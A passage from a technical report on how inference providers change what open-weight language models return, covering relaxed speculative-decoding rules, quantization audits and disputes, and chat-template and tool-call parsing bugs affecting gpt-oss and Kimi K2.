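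Even so, capping the tokens that the draft model overrates seems to prevent much of the loss of quality. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* tested mixtures of the draft and target distributions on MBPP+. With the cap, they scored between 75 and 76 per cent, about the same as the exact rule. A version without the cap scored between 50 and 66 per cent.

*Hibana* (2026), a system for devices whose processors share one memory, uses nearly the same formula but applies it only to tokens that the target model ranks highly. At the tested setting, which multiplies p/q by about 1.65, the server accepted 26 to 43 per cent more tokens per step with no clear loss of accuracy.

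A relaxed rule can make replies longer, so accepting more tokens per step doesn't always produce a faster reply. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance Is Not Speed*, tested five relaxed rules with 12 pairs of target and draft models on six benchmarks. At each rule's loosest setting, the server on average accepted 1.34 times as many tokens per step, but replies were 1.54 times as long. A minority of very long replies raised the average length, and the median increase was 8 per cent. Most of the extra text was in the model's reasoning, and customers who pay by the token would pay more because of it.

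Accuracy fell by at least two points in 198 of the 300 combinations with graded answers. In one of the worst cases, Qwen3-8B used a rule called CACTUS on a set of competition mathematics problems and needed 45 per cent fewer passes of the target model, but accuracy fell from 70 to 23 per cent. The most cautious rule, which can also reject tokens that the exact rule would accept, lost only half a point on average and needed 14 per cent fewer passes. Relaxation can be nearly harmless, but a customer can't tell from the technique's name whether it is.

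### What serving software promises

vLLM's *Speculative Decoding*, a page of the program's documentation, describes its method as lossless in theory, up to the precision of the hardware. The developers test whether samples converge to the target distribution and whether greedy decoding gives the same text with and without a draft model. Wang and colleagues found no relaxed rule among the options of version 0.26.0 and had to modify the code to test theirs.

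SGLang's *speculative decoding* documentation describes rejection sampling as preserving the target distribution. This setting is off by default, but the default can still preserve the distribution. If a draft model always proposes one fixed token, q is 1 for that token, and the exact rule accepts it with probability p(x) and otherwise draws from the remaining tokens in proportion to p. The server can do this without knowing any draft probabilities. SGLang also has two acceptance thresholds, both set to 1.0. Lower values "accept more aggressively", but the documentation for these thresholds has no warning about the output distribution.

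NVIDIA's serving software, TensorRT-LLM, has a mode for DeepSeek-R1 that relaxes the rule for accepting draft tokens. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek R1 MTP Implementation and Optimization* explains that the mode applies only while the model is thinking, because the quality of the thinking may have little effect on the final answer. The server accepts a draft token if it is among the target model's top N tokens and its probability is within delta of the highest. With N = 10 and delta = 0.6, the speed-up rose from 2.16 to 2.33 times, and NVIDIA reported a "slight accuracy drop".

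The meaning of delta is unclear because the blog post subtracts probabilities, whereas NVIDIA's *Speculative Decoding*, the documentation for the same setting, subtracts their logarithms. When delta is 0.6 and the target probabilities are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the blog post's version accepts all four tokens. The documented version accepts only the first two, because the others are less than 55 per cent as probable as the first. A provider that disclosed "delta 0.6" would leave customers unsure which rule it was using. Modular's *SpeculativeConfig* lists a relaxed mode for thinking with the same default values, 10 and 0.6, but the mode is off by default.

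### Why the exact rule can still change the text

The proof is about probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular request will return the same text. Chen and colleagues did not expect identical outputs, partly because speculative and ordinary decoding use random numbers differently. At temperature 1.0, the same seed can therefore give different text with and without a draft model.

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, but speculative decoding can still change its output. The target model scores several positions together, which can change the rounding and therefore which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, as changing the batch size can. Chen and colleagues compared benchmark scores rather than the generated text. With greedy decoding, their summarisation score was 0.157 without the draft model and 0.156 with it.

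The amount of computation can also vary with traffic. At a batch size of 256, draft tokens take up chip capacity that could go to other customers' tokens, so vLLM (2026) introduced a mode that adjusts how much of a draft to check at each step. To reproduce a reply bit for bit, as Cankaya proposes, an auditor would need a record of those adjustments as well as the batch sizes.

The proof also assumes correct code. The number of accepted tokens usually differs between requests in the same batch, so the server has to track each request's position and cached results. A mistake in this tracking can corrupt the reply even if the acceptance rule is exact.

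### What customers should know and what they can detect

A provider can describe its model honestly without telling customers that it uses the exact rule. The draft model then affects speed and rounding, much as a choice of kernel does. Under a relaxed rule, the draft model can also change which replies are likely, so the provider should disclose the rule, its settings and the draft model, and say whether the rule applies to the whole reply or only to the thinking. Restricting the rule to the thinking, as NVIDIA does, reduces the risk, but the provider should still disclose it because the final answer depends on the reasoning before it.

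Customers can't rely on detecting a relaxed rule themselves. In the two-token example, a tester who knew both distributions would typically need about 149 independent draws to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the output distribution was (0.6, 0.4) and not (0.5, 0.5). A real tester would have to estimate the target distribution from a reference deployment, and any difference they found might come from quantization or altered sampling settings rather than a relaxed rule. With a copy of the draft model, the tester could also check whether the replies had shifted towards the draft model's distribution. This may be feasible for DeepSeek-R1, whose public checkpoint includes the module that NVIDIA uses for drafting.

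Tests at temperature zero would not detect typical acceptance, because it reduces to greedy decoding at that temperature. If a provider relaxes the acceptance rule only for thinking and hides the thinking, customers can look only for indirect signs, such as longer billed output or lower accuracy.

Log probabilities could provide better evidence when an endpoint returns them. In the example, a server that reported the target model's values would give A a log probability of −0.69 (a probability of 50 per cent), but A would appear in 60 per cent of repeated draws after the same text. A tester could notice that mismatch without a reference deployment, provided the reported values came from the target model.

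## Quantization and the audit of 31 Llama endpoints

Quantization deliberately accepts larger rounding errors than the incidental ones caused by differences between kernels, because numbers with fewer bits take up less memory and less time to read. The weights of Llama-3.1-70B take up 140 GB in BF16, too much for one 80 GB chip, but only 35 GB at 4 bits, according to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026).

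### From a rounded weight to a different token

Four bits can distinguish 16 values. One simple scheme stores each weight as a whole number from −7 to 7 and keeps one scale for the whole group. The largest weight sets the scale. In a group of four weights whose largest is 0.70, the scale is 0.70/7 = 0.10:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | −0.32 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
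| Stored integer | 7 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Value read back | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Suppose these weights produce the score for token A, and their inputs are 2, 1, 3 and 4. The score is 1.40 − 0.32 + 0.42 + 0.16 = 1.66 with the original weights and 1.40 − 0.30 + 0.30 + 0 = 1.40 with the rounded ones. If the only other candidate, token B, scores 1.50 in both cases, the probability of A falls from 54.0 to 47.5 per cent, and greedy decoding picks B instead of A. A real score depends on thousands of weights, whose errors partly cancel, so most token choices stay the same.

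A single large weight can make the rest of its group less precise. If the first weight were 2.10, the scale would be 0.30 and the third weight would round to zero. Most weights in real models are close to zero, with a few outliers, as ngrok shows for six open models. Good 4-bit formats therefore use small groups, and some also space their values unevenly. FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, can hold 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives, while INT4, the integer format, has evenly spaced values. FP4 has two common versions. MXFP4 gives each group of 32 numbers a scale that must be a power of two, and NVIDIA's NVFP4 gives each group of 16 a more precise scale. FP8 and INT8 are the 8-bit equivalents.

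A provider can quantize a model's weights, its activations and its KV cache. Weights are fixed, so the provider can round them once, in advance. Activations are the intermediate results that pass between layers, so the server has to round them as it computes. Rounding both lets the chip multiply them directly in the lower-precision format. The KV cache grows with every token of a conversation and limits how many customers one chip can serve. Engineers write W4A16 for 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations and W8A8 for 8 bits in both, but neither label covers the cache.

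Models with 4-bit weights can perform differently depending on the precision of their activations, so a provider that discloses only "4-bit weights" omits information that can affect performance. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, compares three NVFP4 variants with the same weight precision. The average over three benchmarks fell by 0.74 points with 4-bit activations and by 0.07 with 8-bit activations, but rose by 0.75 with 16-bit activations.

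Lower precision usually saves money, but not always. On NVIDIA's B300 chip, SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · B300 · Precision comparison* puts the cost of a million tokens at $0.35 in FP8 and $0.43 in BF16. On AMD's older MI300X, SemiAnalysis found that FP8 cost more, at $1.01 against $0.76 for BF16.

### A test that needs only replies

In 2024, a customer who suspected quantization could compare benchmark scores but had no rigorous way to compare the replies themselves. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the question as a standard problem in statistics: given one sample of replies from a reference and another from an endpoint, do both come from the same distribution? The null hypothesis is that, for every prompt x in the test, each reply y has the same probability from both:

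P(y | x) = Q(y | x)

Counting identical replies doesn't work, because two random replies of 50 tokens hardly ever match exactly. Gao and colleagues instead measured similarity by the number of positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. This measure, k(y, y′), is related to the Hamming distance, which counts the positions that differ. The test statistic, the Maximum Mean Discrepancy or MMD, compares average similarity within each sample with average similarity between them:

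MMD = mean k within P + mean k within Q − 2 × mean k between P and Q

For the earlier one-token distributions P = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and Q = (0.60, 0.28, 0.12), the average within samples is 0.540 for P and 0.4528 for Q, and the average between them is 0.488, so the MMD is 0.0168. It would be zero if P and Q were equal.

This measure can also be zero when two models differ, because it compares each position separately. Suppose one model writes "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another writes all four combinations of the two words equally often. Each word appears half the time at each position under both models, so the test can't tell them apart. Gao and colleagues accepted this limitation because more complete measures needed many more samples.

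Even two samples from the same model have an MMD slightly different from zero, so the auditor needs to know how large a value chance alone would produce. One method is to pool the two samples, then repeatedly shuffle the labels that record where each reply came from and recompute the MMD. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the observed one. This permutation method needs no extra replies. For their main results, Gao and colleagues instead drew 1,000 pairs of samples from the reference to see how the MMD varies by chance, which requires more access to the reference.

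### How often the test detects a change

The standard experiment used 25 prompts, each an instruction to continue a Wikipedia passage in one of five languages. With ten 50-token replies per prompt from each side, sampled at temperature 1, the test's median power (the probability that it flags a real difference) was 77.4 per cent.

The commercial audit was done under harder conditions. Endpoints return text, so Gao and colleagues had to compare characters rather than tokens. They also lowered the accepted false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 per cent, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both a 32-bit and a 16-bit copy of Meta's weights. The table gives power in both settings, in per cent. A watermark is a slight bias towards certain tokens, which lets a provider recognise its own text later.

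| Change to the model | Setting | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3 70B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | Experiment | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4-bit weights | Audit | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 8-bit weights | Experiment | 79 | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| 8-bit weights | Audit | 0 | 12 | 100 | 92 |
| Watermark | Experiment | 100 | 62 | 97 | 54 |
| Watermark | Audit | 12 | 45 | 50 | 6 |

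In the audit, the test would almost never have detected an 8-bit version of either small model. In a character-based experiment, increasing the number of replies per prompt from ten to 50 raised the test's power to detect 8-bit Llama-3 8B from 30 to 96 per cent.

The perfect scores for 4-bit weights may overstate how well the test works. The 4-bit copies of both small models solved none of 20 programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, and one wrote a word followed by a row of exclamation marks. Later studies found much smaller losses at 4 bits, so these copies may have been faulty and unusually easy to detect.

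The test could also detect fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. When Llama-3 8B had been trained for one pass over 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It nearly always detected a temperature of 0.5 or 1.5 in place of 1.

### Eleven failures out of 31

Between July and August 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine providers. Endpoints serving the small models had to pass on Wikipedia passages, HumanEval and the conversational requests in UltraChat, while those serving the large models had to pass only on Wikipedia passages. Each test cost less than a dollar. They repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint if at least half the repetitions rejected it.

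Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity and Amazon Bedrock failed on all four models, Groq on both sizes of Llama-3.1, and Fireworks AI on Llama-3.1 8B. Azure, Deepinfra, Together AI, Replicate and Anyscale had no failures, although Anyscale had only one endpoint in the audit.

One of the 11 failures is doubtful because the paper's results for Llama-3 70B on Amazon and Replicate are inconsistent. In the main table, only Replicate fails. In the detailed results, the rejection rates on the Wikipedia prompts are 32 per cent for Amazon and 33 per cent for Replicate, so both would pass. In the combined results, the rates are 58 and 48 per cent, so only Amazon would fail. Perplexity's result is much clearer, since the test rejected all four of its endpoints in every repetition. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo was.

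A failure means that the endpoint's replies followed a different distribution from those of Meta's weights under the auditors' settings, but it doesn't identify the cause. Perplexity's replies were less varied than the reference's, which is as consistent with a lower temperature as with altered weights. An extra system prompt or a different chat template could also cause a failure. Gao and colleagues had to infer the template from the prompt token counts that providers reported, and for Llama-3.1 they used the older Llama-3 template because its counts matched.

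Failing the audit does not prove that a provider was worse. Fireworks failed with Llama-3.1 8B even though it scored 68 per cent on HumanEval, compared with 67 per cent for the 32-bit reference and 26 per cent for Groq.

Passing is even weaker evidence. Together served Llama-3.1 from openly quantized endpoints, all of which passed. An endpoint also passed if it matched either reference copy, even though the 16-bit copy of Llama-3.1 8B scored only 39 per cent on the 20 HumanEval problems. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which reused the test on resellers, cautions that a pass doesn't certify faithful serving. The audit paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

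The audit is now mainly of historical interest. Anyscale withdrew its endpoints during the study, and Together soon split its service into tiers with different precisions. At the time of the audit, only two of the nine providers disclosed any optimisation that alters replies. Together mentioned quantization, and Fireworks mentioned semantic caching, which reuses stored answers for similar prompts. Disclosure has since improved. Fireworks AI now documents how customers can look up a model's precisions, and marketplaces such as OpenRouter label many endpoints. But it remains patchy, and in 2026 Wu and colleagues found six undeclared routes to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A bigger change is that many publishers now release 8-bit or 4-bit checkpoints themselves, whereas in 2024 the open question was whether a provider had quantized a 16-bit original.

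### The dispute over Llama 3.1 405B

Meta helped start this change in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, which needed two machines to run in BF16. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes an FP8 version that leaves the attention layers and the first and last layers unquantized. Unusual tokens such as dates could produce very large activations, and these led to very large scales, so Meta capped the scales at 1,200. Without the cap, the model occasionally wrote corrupted replies even though its benchmark scores stayed high. So Meta checked the final method by having another model score 100,000 replies, and found almost no difference between FP8 and BF16.

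Providers then argued over whose version was faithful. At launch, Together AI advertised "full accuracy with Meta's reference implementation". Days later, Together AI's *Llama 3.1* (2024) argued that endpoints for the same model are not interchangeable. It said the company's FP8 "Turbo" version of the 405B model nearly matched the accuracy of Meta's reference, which also used FP8, and had better quality than other providers' versions. It compared providers using AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 judges replies to 805 instructions.

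Fireworks AI's *How Fireworks evaluates quantization precisely and interpretably* objected to this kind of evidence. It described AlpacaEval's sample as small and its results as noisy, and noted that in Together's own chart some quantized models beat the originals by several points. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 and the quantized version gives it 0.49, a benchmark records a complete failure for a change of 0.02. Fireworks preferred KL divergence, measured at each token of replies written by the 16-bit model. It published results for Llama 3.1 8B as it quantized more parts of the model:

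| Parts quantized | MMLU score (%) | KL divergence while generating |
|---|---|---|
| None (FP16) | 67.6 | 0.000001 |
| Most feed-forward layers | 67.5 | 0.0029 |
| Also the remaining layers and attention inputs | 67.7 | 0.0054 |
| Also the KV cache | 66.5 | 0.0077 |
| Also attention while reading the prompt | 66.1 | 0.0080 |

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose at the second level of quantization even though the model had moved further from the original. Fireworks's own rule of thumb is that values below 0.007 are good enough for high-quality service, but its last two quantization levels exceed that threshold. Fireworks also ran standard benchmarks on its own and Together's versions of the 70B model and found almost no difference.

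Other companies rejected FP8. SambaNova (2024), which makes its own chips, said that providers using NVIDIA chips were "reducing the precision of this model, hurting its accuracy", and that it alone served the 405B model at full precision and 132 tokens per second. Hyperbolic claimed "notably higher quality" for BF16 over competitors' FP8. Neither statement included a measurement of the difference. Some customers had the same impression, including Durner, who thought in *Llama 3.1 405B* that results from Amazon and NVIDIA looked better than those from a quantized "Turbo" endpoint, but noted that neither company was explicit about its precision.

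SambaNova's version was closer to the BF16 weights but further from Meta's model in context length. *High Gear for Llama 3.1 405B* reported that it accepted only about 8,000 tokens, compared with the model's 128,000. A customer with a 50-page contract might have been better served by an FP8 endpoint that accepted longer inputs.

Later evidence favours the FP8 providers on average accuracy. Kurtic, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, tested the whole Llama 3.1 family in FP8, INT8 and INT4. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* reports that the accuracy loss from FP8 was smaller than measurement noise across their more than 500,000 evaluations. Gao and colleagues couldn't run the 405B weights, but they found that four providers' versions were closer to one another than endpoints for the earlier Llama models were. That is reassuring, although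 all four could share the same error.

### Quality losses in recent models

FP8 still lowers benchmark scores only slightly in newer models. *K2-Horizon* reports that its 32-billion-parameter model averaged 89.6 per cent in FP8 and 89.5 in BF16 over seven benchmarks, and that its largest model's FP8 scores were within 0.7 points of its BF16 scores on every benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 1.2 points on average. With NVFP4, the largest model lost 0.6 points and the 32-billion one lost 1.1. All these benchmarks use short prompts, so they provide little evidence about long conversations.

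Results at 4 bits vary more, partly depending on which values the provider rounds. Kurtic and colleagues found that INT4 weights with 16-bit activations often rivalled 8-bit formats. Rounding the activations to 4 bits as well is riskier. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) tested several methods of rounding both to 4 bits in Llama-3.1-8B, and the model kept between 87 and 97 per cent of its BF16 accuracy.

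The loss also depends on the task. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured a loss of 3.8 points on school mathematics but 1.3 on MMLU when Llama-3.1-8B went from BF16 to NVFP4, with 200 questions per test. Small reasoning models can lose more. In *M2XFP* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 12 per cent in MXFP4.

Even two formats with the same number of bits can perform differently. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) found that standard MXFP4 trailed NVFP4 by about 10 per cent on average, and that changing how the values are scaled reduced the gap to less than 1 per cent. A label such as "FP4" is therefore not enough to tell whether a conversion was nearly harmless or damaging.

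### Different answers at the same accuracy

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted "flips", questions whose answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right when a model was compressed. Across seven tasks, six quantization methods changed average accuracy by no more than 2 per cent, but flips reached 13.6 per cent.

The gains and losses balance, even though a wrong answer can change to another wrong answer, because models are less confident in their wrong answers and change them more often. On MMLU, Llama2-70B's preferred option led the next by an average of 0.76 in probability when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A 4-bit version changed 5.0 per cent of the correct answers and 13.2 per cent of the wrong ones. The correct option is also often the runner-up to a wrong answer, which makes a change to it more likely than if the remaining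 options were equally probable.

Two versions of a model that each answer 80 per cent of questions correctly can both be right on as few as 60 per cent. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) derives general bounds on this overlap.

Some of these changes might come from ordinary variation in serving rather than from quantization. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, separated the two. They gave 2,400 questions to two models from Cloudflare, Clef-flash and Clef, which choose one option from a fixed list, and counted how many choices changed:

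| What changed | Clef-flash (9B) | Clef (27B) |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM restarted, BF16 | 0 | 4 |
| vLLM restarted, NVFP4 | 20 | 22 |
| Other serving software, BF16 | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch of 8 instead of 1 | 8 | 15 |
| Another kernel | 10 | 14 |
| 8-bit integer weights (Q8_0) | 21 | 25 |
| FP8 | 51 | 39 |
| 4-bit weights (Q4_K_M) | 139 | 84 |
| NVFP4 | 139 | 136 |

FP8 changed more choices than a restart did, contrary to Blagojevich and Sunderland's prediction. The 4-bit versions changed far more choices than any restart, batch or kernel did, so a tolerance could separate them from noise on this hardware. The 8-bit integer version changed only slightly more choices than restarting an NVFP4 server did.

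On a larger set of 31,275 questions, the 4-bit Q4_K_M version of Clef gave only six fewer correct answers than the original, but 436 answers changed from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right. A business that had checked its important cases on the original would need to check them again on the 4-bit version.

The same thing happens when a language model judges other models' answers. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports that INT4 changed 6.37 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts while its accuracy rose by 0.07 points.

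These results support Fireworks' case for measuring distance from the original, but KL divergence may not be the best measure. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) studied 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The share of positions at which the most probable token changed was close to the total variation distance, with a median ratio of 1.05. When Felicio compared pairs of compression methods across different models and texts, the method that changed more of these tokens got the better score in 11 per cent of cases under KL divergence and 1 per cent under total variation. A published total variation distance of 0.03 would mean that roughly 3 in 100 of the model's top choices had changed.

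### When the original is the 4-bit version

All these comparisons assume that the original model uses more bits than the copy. The term "full precision" was already ambiguous for Llama, since Gao and colleagues used it for 32 bits and SambaNova used it for 16, and it is misleading for some newer models. According to Baseten's *5.1 Quantization*, most models still have BF16 or FP16 as their native format, but training in 8 and 4 bits is becoming more common.

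OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 with the expert weights in MXFP4. In November 2025 Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking with INT4 expert weights and reported its benchmark scores at that precision. Both companies included the rounding in the later stages of training, so the models learned to work with weights that can take only a few values. *M2XFP* measured an average loss of 5.4 per cent for MXFP4 on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but those models were rounded after training, without further training to adjust to the rounding, so the figure doesn't apply to gpt-oss.

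BF16 can hold every MXFP4 weight in gpt-oss exactly, so a provider that advertises the model in BF16 isn't offering a more faithful version. DeepSeek's 8-bit format likewise holds DeepSeek's 4-bit weights exactly.

Switching to another 4-bit format can do more harm, because it rounds the weights a second time. In the group of four weights above, INT4 stored the second weight, originally −0.32, as −0.30. If a provider converts that group to FP4, whose largest value is 6, the scale becomes 0.70/6, or about 0.117, and the nearest available value to −0.30 is −0.35. The FP4 file still has 4 bits per weight, but its weights differ from the INT4 weights that the publisher trained and tested.

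A provider that loads the publisher's 4-bit file unchanged still chooses the precision of the activations and the KV cache. To meet the claim for Kimi K2 Thinking, a provider must therefore use Moonshot's INT4 weights and state how its server rounds everything else.

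## Chat templates, tokenizers and tool-call parsers in gpt-oss and Kimi K2

Two providers can load the same weights at the same precision and still get different benchmark scores, because other software determines the model's input and how much reasoning it does. Users of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b encountered this within two weeks of its release in August 2025. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, ran the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, 32 times through each provider with reasoning effort set to high. Willison (2025) reported the median scores in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* and added an update on 20 August, after some providers had made fixes. The last column of the table comes from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* and covers different tests.

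| Provider | AIME, first run (%) | AIME, 20 August 2025 (%) | Accuracy index, autumn 2026 (% of reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 93.3 | 93.3 | 92 |
| DeepInfra | 93.3 | 93.3 | 98 |
| Fireworks | 93.3 | 93.3 | – |
| Nebius | 93.3 | 93.3 | 102 |
| Novita | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93 |
| Together AI | 93.3 | 93.3 | 81 |
| Parasail | 90.0 | 90.0 | 97 |
| Groq | 86.7 | 93.3 | 90 |
| Amazon | 83.3 | 80.0 | 104 |
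| Azure | 80.0 | 93.3 | 97 |
| CompactifAI | 36.7 | – | – |
| Google Vertex | – | 83.3 | 78 |

The leading providers typically solved 28 of the 30 problems and Azure solved 24. Microsoft's Lucas Pickup confirmed that Azure scored lower because it had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so customers who requested high effort got medium. Microsoft fixed this on all its servers, and Azure's score rose to 93.3%.

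CompactifAI's low score probably has a different cause, since the company sells heavily compressed versions of open models. It had promised in its press release that they "retain original accuracy". Amazon had given no explanation when Willison wrote. Amazon's median fell by a single problem between the two dates, which may be chance. However, ndurner noted in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that Amazon also trailed the leading provider outside mathematics, by 6.3 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

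### Three descriptions of one prompt format

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a prompt format called harmony, which puts the model's thinking, tool calls and messages to the user in separate channels. According to the documentation for OpenAI's harmony library, the model "will not work correctly" without this format. But providers had three descriptions of it: OpenAI's written guide, the library, and the chat template that came with the weights.

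In August 2025, a poster on the Hugging Face page for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b listed several places where the template departed from the guide. When the model told the user its plan before calling a tool, the template put that message in the thinking channel. It also kept old thinking that the poster expected it to drop once a turn was over. In records of past tool calls, it wrote "json" without the special marker that the model puts before that word. The settings file also omitted one of the tokens that should stop the model, so the model kept writing after requesting a tool.

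A maintainer replied that the template followed the library's output because the specification had been changing during development. OpenAI's Dominik Kundel explained that the library adds the special marker only on request, since some built-in tools don't use it. When another user reported that the template ended earlier replies with the wrong marker, Kundel found that the error was in OpenAI's guide, not the template. A provider that followed the guide could therefore have given the model a faulty prompt.

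Tokenizer bugs may have lowered even OpenAI's own benchmark scores for gpt-oss. Fireworks AI found and shared a fix for a bug in the harmony tokenizer code, then reran the tool-calling benchmarks. It believes OpenAI under-reported its scores by 5 to 10 per cent, because of such bugs or a different test set-up. Fireworks sells access to the model, so it has a reason to advertise higher scores. OpenAI later added a compatibility test to the gpt-oss repository, which providers can use to check how they handle tool calls.

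Endpoints still differed a year later. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced an endpoint accuracy index that combines tool use, hard academic questions and recall from long documents. On the tool-use part, some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for a reference deployment. Some also produced far fewer thinking tokens than others at the same effort setting, much as Azure had in 2025. Together AI, which had shared first place in mathematics, scored 81 per cent of the reference deployment's result on the index, while Amazon scored 104 per cent. The two tests measure different things, so these figures don't show that Together got worse, but they do show that a provider can score well in mathematics and still fall short on other tasks.

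### How the K2 Vendor Verifier works

The Chinese company Moonshot AI designed Kimi K2 for agents, which depend on tool calls. After complaints about how the model performed at other providers, Moonshot released a test for those providers in 2025, called *K2 Vendor Verifier*. It sends an endpoint 4,000 fixed requests, each containing a conversation and a list of available tools, and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own API.

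The first measure, trigger similarity, concerns only whether the model calls a tool. Each reply includes a finish reason, which is "tool_calls" if the model called a tool and usually "stop" if it answered directly. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* reproduces a sample request in which the user pastes in text from phone screenshots and muses about scarcity and enlightenment. The model had tools for searching the web and fetching pages, but Moonshot's API answered without using either, so an endpoint that ran a search would be marked wrong.

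Let TP be the number of requests on which both call a tool, FP the number on which only the tested endpoint does, and FN the number on which only Moonshot's API does. Then:

precision = TP/(TP + FP)

recall = TP/(TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

In one test, Kimi K2 called a tool on 1,325 requests when running on vLLM and on 1,274 through Moonshot's API. The published precision and recall imply that 1,086 requests led to a tool call on both. That is 82.0 per cent of the requests with tool calls on vLLM (precision) and 85.2 per cent of those with tool calls through the API (recall), which gives an F1 of 83.6 per cent.

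Even a perfect copy would not score 100 per cent, because the software samples tokens at random. When Moonshot compared its API with itself, F1 averaged 84 per cent for the September 2025 version, K2-0905, and 76 per cent for K2 Thinking. Moonshot set the pass marks at 80 and 73 per cent.

The threshold for K2 Thinking is less demanding than it looks. Moonshot's API called a tool on 1,958 of the 4,000 requests, so an endpoint that called a tool every time would have 100 per cent recall, 49 per cent precision and an F1 of 66 per cent.

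The second measure, schema accuracy, is the share of tool calls whose arguments have the declared structure. The search tool in EvalScope's sample requires a list named "queries", so a call that supplied a single "query" would fail. Neither measure checks whether the endpoint chose the same tool as Moonshot's API or whether its search queries were sensible.

The table shows some of Moonshot's results from 15 November 2025, in per cent. The vLLM and SGLang rows are for the open-source programs themselves.

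| Endpoint | K2-0905: trigger similarity | K2-0905: schema accuracy | K2 Thinking: trigger similarity | K2 Thinking: schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | reference | 100 | reference | 100 |
| Fireworks | at least 80 | 100 | at least 73 | 100 |
| SiliconFlow | at least 80 | 99.8 | at least 73 | 99.0 |
| DeepInfra | at least 80 | 100 | at least 73 | 86.9 |
| Novita | at least 80 | 100 | 72.2 | 96.5 |
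| Chutes | at least 80 | 96.7 | 68.1 | 83.1 |
| vLLM | at least 80 | 76.0 | at least 73 | 87.2 |
| SGLang | at least 80 | 73.1 | at least 73 | 95.5 |
| AtlasCloud | at least 80 | 72.4 | at least 73 | 95.7 |
| Together | at least 80 | 72.0 | at least 73 | 84.6 |
| Groq | 69.5 | 100 | – | – |
| Nebius | 50.6 | 84.5 | – | – |

Groq's tool calls were all valid, but Groq and Moonshot's API often called tools on different requests. Nebius called a tool only 644 times, about half as often as Moonshot. With K2 Thinking, Chutes called tools too often, on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests. A provider's result for one model also doesn't reliably predict its result for another, as DeepInfra's schema scores show.

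### Debugging Kimi K2 on vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer traced some of these failures. The engineer ran K2-0905 on vLLM 0.11.0 and sent it the verifier's requests. Only 248 replies ended in a tool call, and 218 of those were valid. Moonshot's API had produced 1,286 valid calls.

The most damaging fault was that the prompt lacked its final markers, which open the assistant's turn and signal the model to reply. A chat template has an option to add these markers, and Moonshot's code accepted it through a catch-all for extra settings. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the options that the code lists by name, so it dropped this one without reporting an error. The prompt ended with the user's message, and the model continued the conversation as plain text.

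The engineer found this by applying the template outside vLLM and sending the finished text to a lower-level endpoint, which removed most of the failures. Moonshot then listed the option by name in a configuration file, and the engineer proposed a change to vLLM to make it pass on standard options.

The next fault affected conversations that already contained tool calls. A message that calls a tool often has no other text. vLLM converted this empty text into a list containing one empty item, because it stores all messages in a common internal format. The template expected text, so it copied the list into the prompt as `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`. Moonshot changed the template to accept both text and lists.

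The last fault was in the parser. Every tool call has an identifier, which for Kimi K2 should look like `functions.search:2`. If earlier messages from another system contained identifiers such as `search:0`, the model sometimes copied that format and wrote `search:2`. The parser expected the tool's name after a full stop, so it discarded an otherwise correct call. Moonshot's API avoids this by renaming the old identifiers before passing the messages to the model, and Moonshot advises other providers to do the same. The engineer also proposed a more tolerant parser, although correcting the prompts had already made malformed identifiers less common.

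With the same weights, valid calls rose from 218 to about 1,000 (1,007 in the account's table, 971 in its text), an increase of 4.4 to 4.6 times. The account gives scores only before and after all the fixes, so we can't tell how much each contributed, although the engineer considered the missing markers the main source of failed calls. Trigger similarity reached 83.6 per cent, almost the same as Moonshot's API scores against itself.

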